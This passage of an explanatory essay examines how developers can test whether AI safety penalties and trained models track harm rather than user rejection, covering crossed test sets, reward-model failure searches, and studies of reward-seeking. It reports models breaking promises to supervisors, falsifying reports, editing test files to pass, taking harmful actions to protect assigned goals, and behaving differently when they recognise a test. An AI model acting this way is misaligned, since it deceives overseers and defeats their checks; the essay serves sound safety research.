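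The verdict also depends on the choice of facts. A list of deaths from fasting and a set of accounts by grateful believers could both be accurate, yet lead to opposite verdicts. A developer could also decide that anyone who still wants to fast can't be fully informed. The penalty would then enforce the developer's view of harm while appearing to respect the woman's choice.

### Rejection by anyone affected

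A penalty could also count objections from people other than the user, such as a partner who would have to look after her if she collapsed. This partly solves the problem of victims whom nobody notices, because the penalty would depend on what the victims themselves would reject. But the developer must predict who will be affected and how each person will react, and decide how much each objection counts.

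If one objection is enough to block an answer, almost any controversial answer will be blocked. With 20 friends and relatives who each have an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is 64%. Some of them might object to the woman's religion rather than to any danger. Averaging everyone's views avoids such vetoes, but it can give too little weight to the one person who would suffer most of the harm.

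A developer could count an objection only if it concerns an effect on the objector. Someone would still have to decide whether a parent's distress at the fast is such an effect, which is a judgement about harm. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that an AI guided by broad approval could change as people's values change, but that powerful groups could capture it and majorities could endorse evil norms.

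### A limit on harm, with free choice below it

A third option is to rule out answers whose expected harm is above a limit, then choose the remaining answer with the lowest predicted rejection. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that the woman will probably fast without help if the chatbot refuses.

| Answer | Chance of serious injury | Chance that she rejects it |
|---|---|---|
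| Ten-day plan | 6% | 5% |
| Ten-day plan with a medical check and rules for stopping | 2% | 15% |
| Three-day plan | 0.5% | 50% |
| Refusal | 5% | 90% |

A penalty on rejection alone favours the plain ten-day plan, and a penalty on injury alone favours the three-day plan. With a limit of 3%, the chatbot offers ten days with a medical check. Adding the two penalties would give the same result if injury counted between about 2.5 and 23 times as much as rejection. But in a sum, greater popularity can make up for some extra danger, whereas a limit rules out any answer above it, however popular.

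This method needs predictions of both harm and rejection, and mistakes near the limit matter most. If the harm judge estimated the plain plan's risk at 2.9% instead of 6%, that plan would pass and be chosen, because the woman likes it best. Training would tend to reinforce answers that benefit from such mistakes, since it favours the most pleasing answers that pass, as it did with Williams and colleagues' filters. If the judge instead estimated the risk of the plan with a medical check at 4%, the woman would lose an option that the limit was meant to allow.

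Someone also has to set the limit on risk. A single limit of 3% would override the choice of anyone who knowingly accepts a 6% risk. A developer could respect consent better by allowing higher risks for people who choose them than for bystanders. But the chatbot would then have to judge whether the woman understood the risk and was choosing freely, and she could say whatever would get her the plan.

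## How to test whether a penalty or a model tracks harm

A developer who sets a limit on expected harm, as in the fasting example, still has to check that the harm estimate isn't a prediction of what people will dislike. Ordinary test data isn't enough, because harm and rejection mostly occur together in it. The developer needs cases where only one of them occurs, and also has to test the trained model separately, because it may have learned a different rule.

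### Crossing harm with rejection

A crossed test set has equal numbers of answers in each of the four combinations of harm and rejection. Suppose a developer collects 50 answers of each kind, runs the penalty on all 200, and gets these (invented) averages:

| | People reject it | People accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| **Harmless** | 0.70 | 0.05 |

If the developer had tested only harmful answers that people reject and harmless ones that people accept, the penalty would have looked excellent, at 0.88 against 0.05. The other two cells show the problem. The effect of harm is the difference between the rows, averaged over the columns, and the effect of rejection is the difference between the columns, averaged over the rows:

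effect of harm = [(0.88 − 0.70) + (0.25 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.19

effect of rejection = [(0.88 − 0.25) + (0.70 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.64

Rejection therefore accounts for 0.64 of the 0.83 gap. The penalty is also much higher for harmless answers that people dislike than for harmful ones that they like, so if two such answers earned the same task reward, training would favour the harmful one.

If individual penalties in each cell have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each effect is 0.3/√50, or about 0.04. So the penalty responds to harm, but far less than to rejection.

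Test cases in which raters accept harmful output are easiest to build when the developer already knows the truth. In Williams and colleagues' booking service, for example, a developer can show the booking error to some raters, hide it from others, and score both versions. The booking has failed in both, so the harm is the same and only the raters' reaction changes. For cases in which raters reject harmless output, the developer can use correct answers that contradict something the rater firmly believes.

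The rejection label should come from raters' real reactions, and the harm label should come from known facts or later outcomes. If the same people gave both labels after reading the same text, the test would mostly compare two measures of the same opinion.

It also helps to calculate the effects separately for each topic, since a penalty might track harm in home repair but user rejection in food supplements.

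### Which features move the score

Real conversations rarely fall into four equal groups, but a regression can estimate the same effects from uneven data:

penalty = b₀ + b_H · harm + b_R · rejection + b_W · wording + error

Each b shows how much the penalty changes with one feature when the others stay fixed. For the 200 invented cases, with wording left out, b_H is 0.19 and b_R is 0.64, as before.

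The regression needs some cases where harm and rejection differ. If their correlation is ρ, the standard errors are 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as with uncorrelated data. A correlation of 0.95 makes them about 3.2 times as large, so the developer would need about ten times as many cases for the same precision.

Eshuijs and colleagues ran this kind of regression on the satisfaction reward from their simulated-user experiments. Using 15,636 answers that their 11 models gave to gameable users, they tested how well each answer's harm score and simple features of its wording predicted its reward. The table gives the share of the variation in reward that these predictors explained.

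| Setting | Harm score alone | Harm score and wording |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 65% | 70% |
| Advice | 29% | 48% |
| Therapy | 5% | 24% |

In the politics setting, "harm" meant taking the user's side, and the reward mostly measured that. In the other two settings, the reward depended a good deal on wording. Refusals, suggestions to see a professional, and cautious phrases such as "before making" were associated with lower rewards, while questions to the user were associated with higher ones. In the therapy setting, cautious phrases had a larger effect than harm.

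The result for cautious phrases suggests that a model could raise its reward by dropping a warning without changing the rest of its advice.

The reward could still be sensitive to harm in therapy despite the 5% figure, because the models gave mostly mild answers there and a regression can't detect the effect of something that hardly varies. Eshuijs and colleagues make this point, and say that their results describe the answers the models wrote, not every answer the reward might be used to score. They also chose the wording features after looking at the answers whose reward differed most from their harm score, so the features may fit other data less well. A crossed test set avoids the problem of too little variation in harm, because the developer chooses how harmful its answers are.

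### Searching for failures

For several years, researchers have tested how reward models generalise, though usually with qualities other than harm. In an early study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) asked how reward models judge cases where human feedback is unreliable. They built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. By default, the reward models favoured personas that resembled internet text, rather than learning to score how well an answer followed instructions.

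Methods that drew on the reward models' internal representations generalised better than standard fine-tuning, but still often failed to distinguish instruction-following from behaviour that correlated with it. Clymer and colleagues turned the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied a similar idea to truthfulness and instruction-following in a 2025 experiment, and also controlled how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training. A developer could do the same with harm and rejection by training a penalty on cases where the two agree and testing it on cases where they don't.

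These tests contain only the failures that somebody thought of. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method of searching for others. REFORM starts with a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. At each step, the model proposes its most likely next words, and REFORM picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. If the search works, it produces a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and picks words that raise the score.

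They then used these failures to repair the reward model. They wrote variants of the 5% of training pairs that they expected to have the most influence, and kept a variant only if the reward model ranked it wrongly against the other answer in its pair. After they retrained the reward model on these variants with the correct rankings, it performed better on average on test answers to which they had added padding, repetition, capital letters or misspelt harmful words, and about as well as before on ordinary pairs.

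Guiding the search with the reward model mattered most for finding good answers that scored badly. Random changes and prompts based on features people care about found many bad answers that scored well, but were poor at finding good answers that scored badly. In tests of a safety penalty, these good answers are the harmless ones it wrongly penalises.

REFORM is better suited to finding misprediction than to finding decoupling. Its standard for a good answer comes from the same human preferences that trained the reward model. If raters liked a certain kind of harmful answer, the starting model would treat that kind as good, and a high score for it wouldn't count as a failure. To look for accepted harm, a developer would have to start with answers known from other evidence to be harmful and search for wording that lowers the penalty.

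### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader penalises harmful answers that people also reject, three policies behave alike: one that avoids harm, one that avoids rejection, and one that does whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI identified the third kind of behaviour, reward-seeking, by changing what models believed about their grader.

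They first had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, about a fictional world. In this world, the grader rewards one thing and somebody else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and compared them:

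gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each party wants but not how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated any behaviour they described. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because they expected a model to disbelieve some of the odder claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test.

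Their early experiments show why a claim about only one party's wishes isn't enough. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favoured a particular way of writing lists in code. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must endorse EU law, and changed its code. Models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test couldn't show whom a model was trying to please. If the documents also say that the other party wants the opposite, a model can't infer one party's wishes from the other's.

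The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for every version. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its aim only weakly. Changes in the gap are therefore more reliable than its exact size.

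They then tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish the work without it. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
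|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The individual rates are harder to interpret, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than before fine-tuning, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

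Training that rewards cheating can have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, which it learned to pass by editing the files that tested its code. This version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. These figures cover only one preference, about how to write lists in short programs.

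### From reward-seeking to harm

None of this measures harm directly. List formatting is harmless, and the researchers didn't estimate how much a broken promise would harm the supervisor. A large gap shows that a model's good behaviour may disappear if it thinks the grader wants something else, but a small gap doesn't show that the model aims to avoid harm, because a model that aims only to please users would also ignore the grader.

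The researchers suggest that the method could measure other traits, and a developer could adapt it to harm and rejection. One copy of a model would be trained on documents saying that a food supplement damages the liver and that users love to hear it recommended. The other would be trained on documents saying that the supplement is safe and that users hate to hear it recommended. If the model avoids harm, the second copy should recommend the supplement more often, and if it avoids rejection, the first copy should. Adding opposite claims to the two sets of documents about whether the grader penalises injuries or complaints would show whether the model puts the grader's criteria above both harm and rejection.

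Crossed cases can also be used in training, where they should help correct a policy that has learned to avoid rejection instead of harm. Harmful answers that people like would then lose reward, so avoiding rejection would no longer be enough to avoid the penalty. But crossed cases may do nothing about reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader penalises will score as well as one that aims to avoid harm, so training would not favour the one that aims to avoid harm.

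Reward-seeking also has an advantage when training is varied, because it can earn reward in almost any task. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, spread evenly over 50 kinds of task. A trick that works in one kind can earn reward in 2,000 attempts. With 500 kinds, the trick is useful in only 200 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards is still useful in all 100,000. Avoiding harm is a general strategy too, but it would seldom affect the score, because most coding and mathematics problems offer little opportunity to harm anyone.

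The o3 results fit this argument. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties tended to grow during training, while the gaps among users, the leadership and EU law changed little. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and the growth was much clearer on some tasks than on others.

### Varying how severe the harm is

If a model tracks harm, it should avoid severe harm more than mild harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 252 dilemmas that paired 14 goals with 18 harms. In each dilemma, the model could keep its goal only by causing the harm. The paper measured the model's preference from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers.

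They also asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. From these comparisons they built separate scales with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then tested whether the scales predicted its choices in the dilemmas:

preference for the harmful action ≈ α + β_G · importance of the goal − β_H · severity of the harm

This formula explained 56% of the variation in dilemmas not used to fit it. Severity alone explained 30% and importance alone 23%. Letting the effect of importance depend on severity hardly improved the prediction. This suggests that the model treats harm more like a penalty that an important enough goal can outweigh than like a fixed limit, though the formula leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

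The severity scale comes from the model's own rankings. It broadly matches common sense, running from routine disruptions to 100 deaths, but a model that failed to recognise some kind of harm would rank it as mild and act as if it were. A developer would need severity ratings from another source to find these errors. The study also didn't vary whether people would object to the harmful action. Adding that as another term would help show whether the model avoids severe harm as such or only because it predicts that more people would reject it.

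How the researchers presented the dilemmas had a large effect on the model's choices. In short fictional scenarios based on 94 of the dilemmas, the model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in words and 74% of the time when it had to issue a command to a software tool.

They then moved the same dilemmas to a simulated mailbox. The rate of harmful action was 45% when the prompt explained that only the harmful action would save the goal, and 25% when the model had to work this out. When it also had to find the relevant messages, the rate fell to 3%. That sounds reassuring, but Jaipersaud and Creager show that such a rate is a product of two numbers:

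harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the hardest version, the model neither did the harm nor refused in 84% of runs. It did the harm in 2.8% of all runs, which is about one in six (17.5%) of the 16% where it reached a decision. A more capable agent might finish more of its runs, and could then do more harm even if it were no more willing to.

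### What behaviour can't settle

Every test of a trained model so far relies on its behaviour, and there is a mathematical limit to what behaviour can reveal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI system that chooses actions using an internal causal model of the world. Even if the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment and always takes the action it expects to be best, an observer may be unable to tell what it will do in other environments.

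Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% do well on B. The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new patients:

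| Share of new patients expected to do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Second internal model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. Watching an AI treat any number of the original patients wouldn't show which model it had.

An observer also can't tell exactly how much harm the AI believes B causes, but can put it within a range. If A is the default treatment, the harm of B is the share of the original patients who would do well on A but not on B. This share could be zero, and it can't be more than 40%, because only 40% do well on A. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, looking separately at patients with each blood pressure level narrows the range to 0–20%. An AI that believes B harms nobody could therefore behave identically in training to one that believes B harms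 a fifth of patients.

This range depends on knowing what the AI is trying to maximise, which a developer testing for harm or rejection doesn't know. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned a proxy for the intended goal. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to that goal, past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice in a new environment. Past behaviour is more informative if the proxy and the goal are known to usually agree. It is also more informative if the AI has acted competently in several different environments, which is a good reason to run crossed tests even though they can't provide certainty.

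### Recognised tests and shared errors

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes other experiments in which the prompt directly stated the conflicting preferences. One model decided to follow users because it expected graders to reward that choice. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test, and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Their code alone would have suggested that these models put users first. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

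Fine-tuning on documents makes the test harder to spot, but the researchers aren't sure it will keep working. A more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs and hide its real preferences, and its written reasoning might not reveal that it was doing so. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned grading.

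A negative result can also mislead. Models sometimes recalled the documents when asked about them directly but failed to use them in a task, and the researchers suspect this happens more in complex tasks. A small gap could mean that the grader's preferences don't affect the model's behaviour, or that the model didn't recall the claim during the task. Developers should check for recall during the task itself before treating a small gap as reassuring.

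Crossed test sets have a different weakness if a harm judge supplies their labels, because the judge may miss the same harm as the penalty. Suppose a set contains 100 harmful answers that people accept, and the penalty misses 40 of them. If the judge misses 30 of those 40 and catches everything else, only 70 answers will be labelled harmful. The penalty misses 10 of those, so its failure rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%. The other 30 answers are labelled harmless, so the penalty's low scores for them count as correct. Lee and colleagues found that safety judges share many of their misses, so this is a realistic worry. Cases with a known answer, such as a failed booking or a television without the required resolution, avoid this problem.

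A judge that is too lenient causes less trouble in a crossed test than in a live system. Eshuijs and colleagues rated 150 answers themselves and found that their judge ranked answers about as reliably as a person did. But on a five-point scale, it gave the answers from the advice setting an average harm score of 2.5, while the researchers gave them 3.3. If a judge's scores are all too low by the same amount, the error cancels out when a developer subtracts one group's average from another's. The error remains when the developer compares a score with a fixed limit, so a judge that performs well in the crossed test could still let through answers the limit was meant to stop.
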